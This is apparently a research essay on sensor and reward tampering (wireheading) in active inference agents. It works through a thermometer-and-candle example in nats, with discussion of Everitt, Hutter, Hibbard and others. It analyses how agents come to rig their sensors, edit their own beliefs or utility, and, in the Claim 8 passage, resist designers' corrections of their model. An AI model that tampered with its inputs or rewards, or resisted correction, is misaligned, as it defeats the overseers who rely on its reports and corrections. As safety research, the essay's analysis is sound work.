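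Active inference agents usually score each plan before acting, as AIXI does, and they are designed to optimize that score. An agent with a prior preference for "warm" readings would not need Cohen's experiment to find out whether the reading or the room's temperature counts, because its preference already refers to the reading. It would only need to learn that a candle can raise the thermometer's reading.

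In its first and longest phase of training, a language model predicts the next word (strictly, the next token) of existing text, and the training lowers −ln p of the word that actually follows, which is surprisal in the sense used here. The text is fixed, so whatever the model predicts, its next input is the word in the document and not its own guess. In terms of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, no path leads from the model's output to its later input. The model therefore cannot make the text more predictable, though training can improve its predictions.

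Once a language model starts to write, each word it produces becomes part of its own input. This path from output to input is longer when the model works as an agent that edits files, runs programs and reads the results. It can be argued that these models are then predictive agents in the full sense, because further training has given them firm expectations about what sort of assistant they are, and their outputs make those expectations come true.

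A language model's output becomes part of its input, but that alone does not make it a surprise minimizer. Plain sampling picks words in proportion to their predicted probabilities, even when another choice would make the input easier to predict. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, it will write the less likely word four times in ten. Its average surprisal at its own words is then 0.67 nats, although always writing the likelier word would lower it to 0.51.

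Training a language model further on its own transcripts would not necessarily give it an incentive to make its inputs predictable. Ordinary prediction training takes each transcript as fixed and raises the probability of its contents, without rewarding the model for having written something easy to predict. The incentive would appear if developers rewarded the model for the predictability of its later inputs, as SMiRL does with its agents. Such a model could earn a high reward by repeating the same line, or by steering a conversation towards replies it can predict.

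## Whether seeking information keeps the agent honest

The argument that an agent will always prefer tampering assumed that it places no value on information. Most active inference agents do value it, because they rank plans by expected free energy. They would learn nothing from a thermometer with a candle under it, but unlike Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, they also want warm readings. Whether they tamper therefore depends on how many warm readings they will give up for information.

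### Risk, ambiguity and information gain

Let q(s | π) and q(o | π) be the states and readings that the agent predicts if it follows a plan π, and let p̃(o) be its prior preference over readings. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, sets out two equivalent forms of the score, which the agent tries to make as low as possible. The first is risk plus ambiguity:

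G(π) = D_KL[q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)] + E[H(p(o | s))]

Risk measures how far the predicted readings depart from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the entropy the readings would still have if the agent knew the state, averaged over the states it expects. A thermometer that errs one time in ten has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) in any room.

The second form is minus the expected information gain, minus the expected log preference:

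G(π) = −E[D_KL[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)]] − E[ln p̃(o)]

The information gain is how far a reading would shift the agent's beliefs about the state, averaged over the readings it might get. The last term is the expected surprisal of the readings under the agent's preferences. The forms agree because the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted readings minus the ambiguity, which means that readings are informative when they vary and the state explains the variation.

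In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) compare the drive to minimize ambiguity to searching for lost keys under a streetlight, where the searcher can at least tell whether they have found them. They argue that this drive leads an agent to observations that let it recognize the state of the outside world. That holds when the sensor's readings depend on that state. But a dial that always reads "warm" has no ambiguity, because its reading is certain in every state, and an agent can't recognize anything from it. The ambiguity term therefore favours tampering that fixes the reading, such as using a candle to keep the dial at "warm".

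### The fire and the candle in nats

Suppose the agent knows that its room is cold, and prefers "warm" readings with a probability of 0.99. (Its earlier preference came to 0.82.) If it lights a fire, the room will be warm with probability 0.8, and the thermometer is right nine times in ten. The chance of a "warm" reading is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The candle leaves the room cold but always produces the observation "warm". The agent can consider using the candle only if the likelihood in the formula depends on the action as well as the state.

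| | Light a fire | Hold a candle to the thermometer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the room is warm | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chance of a "warm" reading | 0.74 | 1 |
| Risk | 0.632 | 0.010 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected surprisal | 1.205 | 0.010 |
| Information gain | 0.248 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.957 | 0.010 |

The agent chooses the candle by a wide margin. The fire gets credit for the 0.248 nats of information it would provide, but the penalty for the one reading in four that comes out "cold" is far larger.

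### Whether surprise minimization requires curiosity

Defenders of active inference often present the information term as a consequence of minimizing surprise. Seth and colleagues write that such terms arise naturally from the mathematics instead of being "bolted on ad hoc". They cite *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who are also Seth's three co-authors. But that paper comes close to arguing the opposite.

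Millidge and colleagues ask what ordinary free energy becomes when an agent applies it to observations it has not yet made. They argue that the natural answer keeps the same terms and averages them over the predicted observations, and they call the result the Free Energy of the Future. Like ordinary free energy, it is an upper bound on surprisal. It consists of an accuracy term and the information gain, and because the information gain has a plus sign, an agent that minimizes the total would pursue its goals while exploring as little as possible. Similarly, a perceiver that minimizes ordinary free energy tries to move its beliefs no further than the data require. Expected free energy is the Free Energy of the Future minus the information gain, so its definition builds in the agent's curiosity.

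In the thermometer example, the Free Energy of the Future equals the expected surprisal if the agent updates its beliefs exactly. It is 1.205 for the fire, and subtracting 0.248 gives the expected free energy of 0.957 in the table. Expected free energy is thus a lower bound on expected surprisal, the quantity it is supposed to stand in for, and an agent can lower it by widening the gap between the two. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* describes expected free energy as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior", and *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) recovers it by adding constraints to a standard free energy. Both fit Millidge and colleagues' account better than Seth and colleagues'. A designer may have good reasons to include the information-seeking term, but an agent can minimize surprise without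 it.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the Free Energy of the Expected Future, which measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants. It keeps the same information term but drops the penalty for ambiguity. The fire now scores 0.632 and the candle still scores 0.010. The fire would win for any preference up to about 0.90, but the additional 0.325 nats of credit that make this possible come from the thermometer's random errors.

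### How strong the preference can be

With ordinary expected free energy, the fire beats the candle if

0.26 × ln(P / (1 − P)) < 0.248

where P is the preferred probability of "warm" and 0.26 is the chance that the fire ends in a "cold" reading. This holds when P is below 0.72. Even the agent with the milder preference of 0.82 would use the candle.

Wei (2024) gives the general rule in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. If a designer derives the preference from a reward R by setting p̃(o) proportional to exp(λR(o)), minimizing expected free energy means maximizing the reward plus 1/λ times the information gain. A stronger preference means a larger λ and less weight on information. With a reward of 1 for "warm" and 0 for "cold", a preference of 0.99 for "warm" corresponds to a λ of 4.6, so a nat of information is worth about a fifth of the difference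 in reward between the two readings.

A designer could therefore make the agent honest by making it care less about warmth, but this soon makes it worse at its job. Wei warns that information can distract an agent from its task, because the information term rewards it for being able to learn. Suppose the agent also has some damp wood, which catches only half the time. The outcome is less certain, so the agent learns more from the reading, 0.368 nats instead of 0.248. If P is below 0.62, the agent prefers the damp wood. It lights a proper fire only between 0.62 and 0.72, and above that it uses the candle. A designer would have to recalculate this narrow range for every stove and every thermometer.

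### What the agent can still learn

A designer could instead leave the preference at 0.99 and give the agent more to learn, but the thermometer alone cannot provide enough information. The fire would have to yield 1.195 nats to match the candle, and a reading with two possible values can provide at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

The agent can also learn about its own model. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish salience, the information a plan is expected to yield about hidden states, from novelty, the information it is expected to yield about the model's parameters. If the agent has never used this stove, and lighting it would show which of three equally likely explanations of how it works is right, the fire yields an additional ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of information. This lowers the fire's score to −0.14, which is better than the candle's score.

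The agent can earn that bonus only once, so holding the candle to the thermometer scores higher again the next evening. Curiosity about the stove leads the agent to light it but doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the thermometer, because even on the first evening it can light the stove, watch how it works, and hold the candle to the thermometer at the same time, for a score of −1.09.

In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) built agents of this kind for three continuous control tasks. The agents explored efficiently and needed about a tenth as much experience as a strong conventional learner. They saw the full state of their world and only had to learn how it worked. The results are good evidence that the information term makes agents explore, but the experiments didn't test tampering, because the agents had no sensor to tamper with. The design also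 scores preferences on a separate reward channel, while the agent learns from everything else it observes. An agent that could rig only the reward channel would therefore lose little of the information it learns from.

The information term does not protect against swapped labels either. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 that the room is cold. If it swaps the labels on the thermometer, the chance of a "warm" reading is 0.74 and the information gain is 0.248. The expected free energy is 0.957, the same as for the fire, even though the room is probably cold. The two plans would score the same whatever weight the information term had.

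In one common class of models, the information term cannot separate any plans. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, proved that if the world changes linearly and all the noise is Gaussian, minimizing expected free energy produces no purposeful exploration. Corva shows why. For a sensor that reports a single quantity directly, the information gain is

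½ ln(1 + Σ/R)

where Σ is the variance of the agent's prediction of the state and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. An action that pushes the state up or down changes the predicted mean, which does not appear in the formula. Every plan therefore teaches the agent the same amount.

A heating pad that adds exactly ten degrees to every reading has the same effect on the formula. It shifts the mean of the readings but changes neither variance, so the agent loses no information by using it.

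Corva restores the curiosity by letting the noise depend on the state, as when a sign becomes harder to read from further away. In his example, Σ is 2 and the noise variance R is 1 + x², where x is the predicted position. Staying at 0 gives a noise variance of 1 and an information gain of 0.55 nats, while moving to 2 gives a variance of 5 and a gain of 0.17 nats. The agent therefore has a reason to go where its sensor works well and to avoid tampering that makes the sensor noisier, but it still has no reason to avoid the heating pad.

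### Noise that looks like knowledge

Some kinds of curiosity can give an agent a motive for tampering. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker prefers improbable histories, and in a world with chance events, a stream of random noise is about as improbable as a history can be. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau acknowledged that the agent works only in deterministic environments and might otherwise stare at a detuned television forever. He added that one could well consider this "self-delusion".

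Orseau et al.'s repair changes what the agent tries to maximize. The original agent values how unpredictable its observations are, so *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls it entropy-seeking. The repaired agent is information-seeking, and values how much it expects its observations to change its beliefs about which world it is in. The two coincide when every possible world is deterministic, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

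The entropy-seeker and the information-seeker behave differently when a sensor makes random errors. After the fire, the honest thermometer's reading has an entropy of 0.573 nats, while a dial rigged to show "warm" or "cold" at random has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the entropy-seeker rigs the dial. The information-seeker leaves the thermometer alone because the honest reading gives it 0.248 nats of information and the random one gives it none. Expected free energy avoids the entropy-seeker's incentive to tamper, because its information gain subtracts the entropy that comes from noise.

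However, the agent has to know that the readings are noise. If it starts out considering every frequency of "warm" readings on the rigged dial, from 0 to 1, equally likely, it gains 0.193 nats of information about that frequency from the first reading. After a hundred readings split about evenly, it gains only 0.005 nats from the next one, so it would watch the noise for a while and then lose interest.

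Orseau et al. also show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead into traps it cannot escape. A device that permanently blinded the agent would be such a trap, but a candle would not, because the agent can remove it. The agent's only goal is knowledge, so these results do not show what it would do if it also wanted the dial to read "warm".

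### The later cost of a blinded sensor

The best reason for a surprise minimizer to keep its thermometer accurate is that it will need accurate readings to make good choices later, which has little to do with curiosity for its own sake. Seth and colleagues used this long-run argument against the dark room, and it works just as well against the candle. It also holds up against Millidge and colleagues' criticism, because it does not depend on where the information term comes from.

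The fake diamonds had a similar drawback, because they hid part of the grid from the agent. Everitt and colleagues write that the incentive to tamper is "somewhat curtailed" when an agent and its reward function share the same observations. False observations raise the reward now but lead the agent to choose worse actions, which earn less reward later.

Let the agent light a fire every evening and decide whether to use the candle as well. With the candle, its expected free energy is 0.010 instead of 0.957, so each rigged reading saves it 0.947 nats. But it no longer notices when the fire has failed, as it does one evening in five. Suppose that one unnoticed failure in twenty bursts a water pipe. The agent has enough wood to relight the stove whenever the dial reads "cold", though not enough to do so every evening as a precaution. The honest thermometer catches nine failures in ten, so the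 candle raises the chance of a burst pipe by

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.009

The agent also has a floor sensor that it cannot rig and that it expects to read "dry" with probability 0.999. Each "wet" reading is 6.91 nats more surprising than a "dry" one. If the floor would be wet for only one reading, using the candle adds 0.06 nats of expected surprise, and the agent uses it. If the floor would stay wet for 16 or more readings, the candle adds more than 0.947 nats, and the agent leaves the thermometer alone.

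The argument can work, but only if the harm lasts, the agent plans far enough ahead to count it, and a second sensor records it accurately. Because surprisal is logarithmic, even a very unlikely reading adds only a few nats, so a brief disaster adds little to the total. If the agent could also rig the floor sensor, the flood would add no surprisal.

Many active inference agents cannot represent this argument. Wei points out that plain expected free energy scores a fixed sequence of actions as if the agent would never update its beliefs on the readings it gets along the way. "Relight the stove if the dial reads 'cold'" is not a fixed sequence, so the score leaves out the thermometer's value in making that plan possible. The honest thermometer gets only its 0.248 nats of information gain, whether or not a pipe is at risk. In the example, such an agent would use the candle however long the flood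 lasted.

Friston and colleagues proposed a "sophisticated" version in 2021, which scores each plan by the beliefs the agent will hold after future observations. The agent can therefore take into account how a thermometer reading would change its beliefs. This version also keeps the information term, which Wei thinks may lead the agent to collect more information than it needs.

Wei treats the information term in the plain version as a rough substitute for the missing foresight. He starts from the value of information in decision theory, which is how much better an agent can expect to do if it can act on what it observes. This is never negative for an optimal agent, and it is zero for an observation that would not change any choice. Information gain measures the change in belief instead, but the two often go together. Wei proves that adding the information term lowers an upper limit on how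 far an agent that ignores future readings can fall short of the best possible policy.

That result offers limited reassurance about the thermometer. The proof assumes that the agent learns at least 2 nats at every step, but it can learn at most 0.693 nats from a reading with two possible values. More importantly, the best policy in Wei's comparison is the one that earns the most reward, and the reward is the log preference for readings. If the agent can rig the readings without consequences, that policy is to rig them, so a closer approximation to it would be no more honest.

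### When blindness is cheap

A spare thermometer prevents most of the information loss from tampering. Suppose the agent has no preference about what the spare reads and leaves it alone. It can then hold the candle to the first thermometer, watch the second, and relight the stove whenever the second reads "cold". The spare alone provides 0.248 nats of information, and the two together would provide 0.365 if neither were rigged, so rigging the first loses only 0.117 nats. The agent will leave the first thermometer alone only if its preference for "warm" is below 0.61.

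Adding sensors to make a robot more reliable may also reduce what the robot loses by tampering with one of them.

A safe environment has a similar effect. If the building's water is off for the winter, no pipe can burst and no later choice depends on the thermometer. The agent may be able to create such conditions itself. Suppose it must accept 10 nats of unwelcome readings to drain the pipes. It makes up for these after 11 evenings with the candle, and from then on it has no reason to stop under the long-run argument.

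Lastly, an agent that heats its room well has less reason to keep its thermometer honest than one that heats it badly, because it has less left to find out. Suppose the agent improves its stove until the fire fails only one evening in a hundred. The room is now almost certain to be warm, so a thermometer reading gives the agent only 0.017 nats of information. But the thermometer still errs one time in ten, and the candle still saves 0.479 nats per reading by removing those errors. The danger of missing a failed fire has shrunk by a factor of twenty, so the floor would now have to stay wet for more than 150 readings before the honest thermometer was worth keeping.

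## Preferences about the world instead of preferences about readings

An agent that prefers "warm" readings leaves its thermometer alone only if it gains enough from accurate readings. A more direct fix is to make the agent prefer a warm room. It then scores each plan by the state it believes the plan will bring about, regardless of what it expects to observe. The agent gains nothing by holding a candle to the thermometer, because it knows the room will stay cold.

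### Utility computed from a model

The researcher Daniel Dewey took a step in this direction in 2011 by proposing agents that compute their utility themselves from their history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues report that he called this observation-utility maximization. Such an agent has no reward signal to seize, but it may still be able to satisfy its utility function with false observations, for instance by putting a picture in front of its camera.

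A designer can prevent tampering in principle, because the agent's history records its actions as well as its observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed plan reliably does the task, the designer can choose a function of the history that rewards the agent only while it follows that plan. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the function would reward only stepping up, stepping right and stopping. But a designer who already knows the right plan could program it directly.

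Hibbard computes utility in two steps instead. The agent infers a model of the world from its history, and then applies its utility function to the states in that model. Since it can't be sure which states occurred, it takes an average:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the model that best explains it, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states.

One of his examples works like a coin that someone tosses every four steps and shows the same face until the next toss. At each step the agent guesses which face the coin will show next, and gets a utility of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. It normally sees the coin, but it can replace what it sees with a face it chooses.

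If the agent watches the coin, it knows the next face at three steps out of four and has an even chance of guessing it at the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it always replaces its view, it has to guess blindly and averages 0.5. Its utility depends on the coin in its model, so it watches. An agent whose utility depended on matching the face it *saw* would replace its view, because it could then make the picture agree with every guess and get 1 each time.

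Hibbard concludes that the agent will not delude itself, but the example supports a slightly weaker claim. The agent needs to look only once after each toss, and it could rig its view at the other three steps and still average 0.875. It therefore has a reason to keep its view clear when there is something to learn, but at other times it has no reason either to rig its view or to keep it clear. Hibbard himself notes that, similarly, an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world places no further value on observing.

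The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes describing the target in words or pictures and having the agent match the description to part of the model once it has learned it. His example of a realistic target is the health of a particular person, John Smith. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

A wrong match may be worse than none. If "the temperature here" matched the air around the thermometer's bulb, the candle would satisfy the agent's preference completely. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* formalizes this problem by defining a state that includes the condition of the agent's sensor, and a utility equal to the sensor's reading. The agent then has a preference about states but still jams its sensor at the maximum. To remove the incentive, the utility function has to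 ignore the part of the state that describes the sensor.

### The fire and the candle again

Active inference allows preferences about the world. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) defines an agent's preferences as a distribution over either states or observations. Da Costa and colleagues give formulas for both, though when they wrote, the standard software defined preferences over observations.

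With preferences over states, the risk in expected free energy compares the predicted states with the preferred ones. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, write the score as

G(π) = D_KL[q(s | π) ‖ p̃(s)] + E[H(p(o | s))]

The second term is ambiguity, as before. Suppose the agent in the cold room has preferences that assign probability 0.99 to a warm room. The fire still works with probability 0.8, and the thermometer is still right with probability 0.9. The agent can also choose to both light the fire and use the candle.

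| | Light a fire | Hold a candle to the thermometer | Do both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the room is warm | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Risk over states | 0.429 | 4.605 | 0.429 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.754 | 4.605 | 0.429 |

The agent now favors lighting the fire over the candle by a wide margin, whereas it chose the candle when it preferred "warm" readings.

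The ambiguity column shows the remaining problem. A stuck dial has no ambiguity, so the candle gives the agent a 0.325-nat advantage even though the agent no longer cares what the dial reads. If the fire works less than about 3.7 per cent of the time, this advantage outweighs the small chance of a warm room, and the agent again prefers the candle. It loses little by doing so, because the fire would rarely have worked. The last column shows a more serious problem. However well the fire works, the agent prefers doing both to lighting the fire alone, and jamming the dial at "cold" would suit it equally well.

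A designer could replace the ambiguity term with information gain. The two versions of the formula agree when the preferences are about readings but differ when they are about states. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) scores plans by information gain and fit to preferences, and allows the preferences to be about hidden states. Lighting the fire then scores 0.929 − 0.248 = 0.681, where 0.929 is the expected surprisal of the room's state under the agent's preferences and lower scores are better. Adding the candle destroys the information and raises the score to 0.929, so the agent leaves the thermometer alone. Swapping the labels on the dial would leave the score at 0.681, so the agent has no motive to do it, and it would still know how to read the dial if it did.

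The repair has a theoretical drawback. Champion and colleagues looked for a single definition of expected free energy from which all its usual versions follow. The definition that has a justification yields risk over states plus ambiguity, and one rearrangement of it, but not the version with information gain. A designer who wants the thermometer to stay accurate therefore has to choose the information-gain term for its effects.

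They also found a definition that yields every version, but it has no justification so far and permits only some preferences over readings. In the thermometer example, even a room that is certainly warm produces a "warm" reading only nine times in ten, so no preference about rooms implies a preference of 0.99 for "warm" readings. A preference of 0.99 for a warm room implies a preference of 0.892 for "warm" readings. These two preferences are consistent, but an agent that used the second to score readings, instead of scoring the room, would still choose the candle over the fire, because 0.892 is above the limit of 0.72.

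An agent that plans ahead has a further reason to keep the thermometer accurate. Suppose it can relight the stove once if the dial reads "cold", with the same 0.8 chance of success. The chance of ending with a warm room rises to

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.944

and the risk falls from 0.429 to 0.052. Even if the agent has to add 0.325 for the ambiguity of the reading, the total of 0.377 beats the 0.429 it could get by lighting the fire and rigging the dial.

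### Reward as evidence

Someone has to specify the preferred state, which is hard when the goal is as vague as making people happy. Reward is more convenient because people can reward results they like without defining them. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter try to keep that convenience and remove the incentive to tamper. Their agent assumes that there is a true utility function and tries to maximize that function instead of reward. It uses reward as evidence about the function, as someone who wants a warm room uses a thermometer reading as evidence about the temperature.

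Everitt and Hutter's chess example shows that this change is not enough by itself. The agent can reach a neutral position, which is worth 0, or lose. It believes there is a 2/3 probability that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 probability that losing is worth 1. It can also set its own reward signal. If it loses on purpose and fixes the signal at 1, the reward it receives will be consistent only with losing being worth 1. It will then be certain that this is what losing is worth, so it values the plan at 1 and chooses it. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, their agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

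The restriction they add is a test of each action. The agent has one forecast of the reward it will actually receive in a state, B(r | s), and another of the reward it would receive if the signal honestly reported the true utility, C(r | s). It may take an action only if the two forecasts agree,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

in every state that the action might produce. After a loss, an honest signal would be 1 with probability 1/3, while the rigged signal is certain to be 1, so the rigged loss fails the test. An honest loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. In general, the value of a permitted action depends only on the states that it leads to and on what the agent already believes about utility.

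A similar test would work for the thermometer. In a cold room, an untampered dial reads "warm" with probability 0.1. The candle raises that to 1 and swapped labels raise it to 0.9, so the test rules out both. The information term could not detect the swap. The designer also does not have to list the ways of tampering in advance, as long as the agent can forecast their effects.

The agent can still tamper with its reward signal in some cases. Both of its hypotheses about chess predict a reward of 0 in the neutral position, so it may jam the signal at 0 there, though it has no reason to. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that the agent's two forecasts already agree wherever the signal has not been tampered with.

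Everitt and Hutter tried the method on a toy problem with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. A reward maximizer always went to a state where the signal was stuck at its maximum of 3. The other agent formed its beliefs about utility from two states that the researchers knew were undistorted, and under most settings only undistorted states passed its test. Both agents could go directly to any state they chose, so the experiment checks the mathematics more than it tests a learning agent.

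### Whether sensory evidence can support a preference about the world

A self-evidencing agent might seem unable to prefer a warm room to a warm sensor reading, since it receives only readings. Hohwy accepts that such an agent cannot rule out that an evil demon controls all its senses. He adds that in a sense the agent "need not care", because it succeeds as long as it keeps its prediction error low. An agent that doesn't care whether a demon supplies its inputs might not care whether it supplies them itself.

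But tampering differs from deception by a demon because an agent can't tell whether a demon is already at work, whereas an agent deciding whether to use a delusion box knows what the box will do. Everitt and Hutter compare the choice to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a life of pleasant delusions. They write that a reward maximizer would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function about the world would not.

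This answer works only if the agent's preference is about the room. Hohwy suggests this is possible because the parts of an internal model get their content from their causal and statistical roles. An arm is whatever tends to go up when friends are near, and less so when it is tired or carrying something heavy. On the same account, a warm room is whatever follows from lighting fires, makes the dial read "warm", keeps the skin comfortable and stops the pipes from freezing. The air around the bulb has a different role, because it moves the dial but does nothing for the pipes. An agent with both in its model can prefer one to the other. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) also describes risk as the divergence of *external* events from prior preferences, so the theory allows preferences about the world.

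Hibbard describes an agent that learns about something it never observes. The agent receives two true-or-false readings, which usually run through a repeating cycle of seven steps. Two such readings have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the agent has to add a third variable to its model. Its utility depends on this hidden variable. The agent can overwrite its readings for a while, but when it stops, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached without the tampering. Tampering therefore gives the agent evidence that something continues behind the readings.

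The hidden variables also have a small chance of leaving their cycle at each step, so old observations gradually go out of date. An agent that blinded itself would slowly lose track of the variable its utility depends on, and Hibbard proves that the agent chooses not to blind itself.

Hohwy also argues that even a deceived agent gets something right. When the agent acts, the demon has to supply consequences that fit, so the demon's workings must share much of the causal structure that the agent expects of the world. However, Hohwy sets aside the case in which the agent's actions lead directly to its sensory states. A jammed dial comes close to that case. It shows "warm" whatever happens in the room, so nothing behind it needs to resemble a warm room.

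A harder case is a simulator that reproduces the room, the pipes and the agent's own skin, and responds correctly to everything the agent does. If a warm room is whatever has the right causal role, then an agent that had spent its whole life in the simulator would have preferences about simulated warmth, and the simulator would satisfy them. An agent outside can still tell real warmth from simulated warmth, because its model contains both the room and the simulator. Whether it would keep that distinction after years inside depends on how its model changes.

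### Tampering that the agent does not know about

A preference about the world can prevent only tampering that the agent's model represents. Suppose somebody else holds the candle to the thermometer. The agent has lit its fire and gives a probability of 0.8 that the room is warm. When the dial reads "warm", it raises this to 0.72 / 0.74, or 0.97. If the fire has gone out, the agent will not relight it, because it thinks it already has the warm room it wants.

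*One Agent per Zone* (2026) describes an active inference controller for heating and cooling. In its model, the probability of each reading depends on the hidden state and not on the controller's actions. Such a controller could not plan to rig a thermometer, because it cannot represent the plan. For the same reason, it would treat readings from a rigged thermometer as genuine. Its preferences are about observations, but replacing them with preferences about states would not help here.

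Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is true, but a model accurate enough to avoid such mistakes can still leave out a rare sensor fault.

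Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward signal stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, because they think self-delusion usually takes effort and is unlikely to happen by accident. They concede that their result doesn't prevent other people from tampering with the agent, and anyone who benefits from deceiving it has a motive to make that effort. If its model allows for such tampering, an agent that cares about the room still has a reason to look for it, for instance by checking a second thermometer.

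### Tampering with beliefs

An agent can score only the state it believes the room is in, so changing its preferences from readings to states also gives it a new target for tampering, its own beliefs. Suppose the agent in the cold room could edit its model so that it would be 99 per cent sure the room was warm, whatever the dial read. The risk is 0, the best possible result, if the agent scores this plan by what it will believe afterwards, but 4.605 if it uses its present model, which predicts that the room will stay cold.

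An agent might also replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that an agent that judges such changes by its present utility function will not make them, assuming that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. For example, a function that rated every room as warm would be easy to satisfy, but the agent would reject it because the cold rooms that followed would score poorly under its present function.

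Everitt and colleagues apply this reasoning to what they call belief-based rewards, which take the agent's belief about the world as input. Observations matter only because they keep that belief accurate. Rewards of this general kind can work in practice: when Rhinehart and colleagues rewarded an agent for its beliefs instead of its observations, it left the empty room and stopped the particles.

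Changes to the model cause trouble even if nobody intends deception. One model might record 90 per cent confidence that the room is warm as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would then mistake warm for cold, and the agent would start trying to cool the room. More training could have this effect, as could tampering.

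How an agent deals with this depends on how it plans. In Claim 8, an agent that considers how later changes to its predictive model will alter its behaviour may want to preserve that model, so that its future actions serve its present aims. This would protect the model from corruption, but the agent might also resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in it. The agent could instead accept the new model if someone updated the reward function to match.

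Claim 9 concerns an agent that plans as if its current model will choose all its future actions. This agent has no incentive to influence its future model, so it neither corrupts nor defends it. But because it doesn't plan for updates to the model, it may start work that it later undoes. Everitt and colleagues make the same comparison for changes to the reward function, where the choice depends on whether protecting against accidents matters more than letting the user make corrections.

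Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a supplier monitors the agent's beliefs and delivers wood whenever the agent believes its room is cold. The agent could then get a warmer room by holding a false belief, so it would have a reason to interfere with its model even though it cares only about the real temperature.

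The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may be able to earn reward by getting into a belief state that the function wrongly scores as success. In a neural network, the belief may be a long list of unlabeled numbers, and nobody may know which of them represent the temperature. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent that does not tamper with its model keeps a stable relation between states and beliefs, which makes the beliefs interpretable "at least in principle".

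Finally, the beliefs have to contain the relevant facts. If a model learns only by predicting later observations, keeping track of the room helps it only if some later observation could depend on the room. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it after tampering, because trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes. Remembering where the real diamonds are therefore improves its model's predictions. If every sensor were permanently stuck, the model could predict its inputs perfectly without representing the room, and the agent's beliefs might then contain no estimate of the room's temperature for a reward function to use.

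## Turning the evidence down: sensory attenuation and hallucination

An agent can weaken its sensors' influence without altering them by giving their readings less weight. The agent in the cold room did this when it came to regard its thermometer as no more informative than a coin toss and kept believing that the room was warm. Active inference implies that people also discount their senses whenever they move, and a leading theory of hallucination holds that people who hallucinate give their senses too little weight compared with their expectations.

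### The price of ignoring a reading

Precision, the inverse of variance, determines how much an expectation and a reading each contribute to a belief. If the agent expects a temperature μ, the thermometer shows o, and the uncertainty about both follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, the best estimate is

estimate = (π_prior × μ + π_sensor × o) / (π_prior + π_sensor)

Here π stands for a precision, not for a plan as in the formulas for expected free energy. Suppose the agent expects 20 degrees and its thermometer reads 10. If its prior and the thermometer are equally precise, it settles on 15. If its prior is nine times as precise, it settles on 19, so the cold reading barely changes its estimate.

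Hohwy explains attention in the same terms. Attending to a signal means expecting it to be precise, so that its prediction errors change beliefs more. An agent therefore needs a model of how noisy its sensors are as well as a model of the world.

Ignoring a reading has a price, because an agent that expects large errors has to spread its predictions thinly. Let e be the gap between the predicted and the actual reading, and π the precision of the prediction. The surprisal of the reading is then

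½πe² − ½ ln π + a constant

The first term falls as the agent becomes less sure of its prediction, but the second rises. For an error of 10 degrees, leaving out the constant:

| Precision π | Size of error the agent expects | First term | Second term | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 degree | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 10 degrees | 0.50 | 2.30 | 2.80 |
| 0.0001 | 100 degrees | 0.005 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

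Distrusting the thermometer reduces surprisal only up to a point. Surprisal is lowest when π = 1/e², where the agent expects errors of about the size it gets. Over many readings, the best precision is one divided by the average squared error, so an agent that minimizes surprisal has a reason to trust each sensor about as much as the sensor's accuracy warrants.

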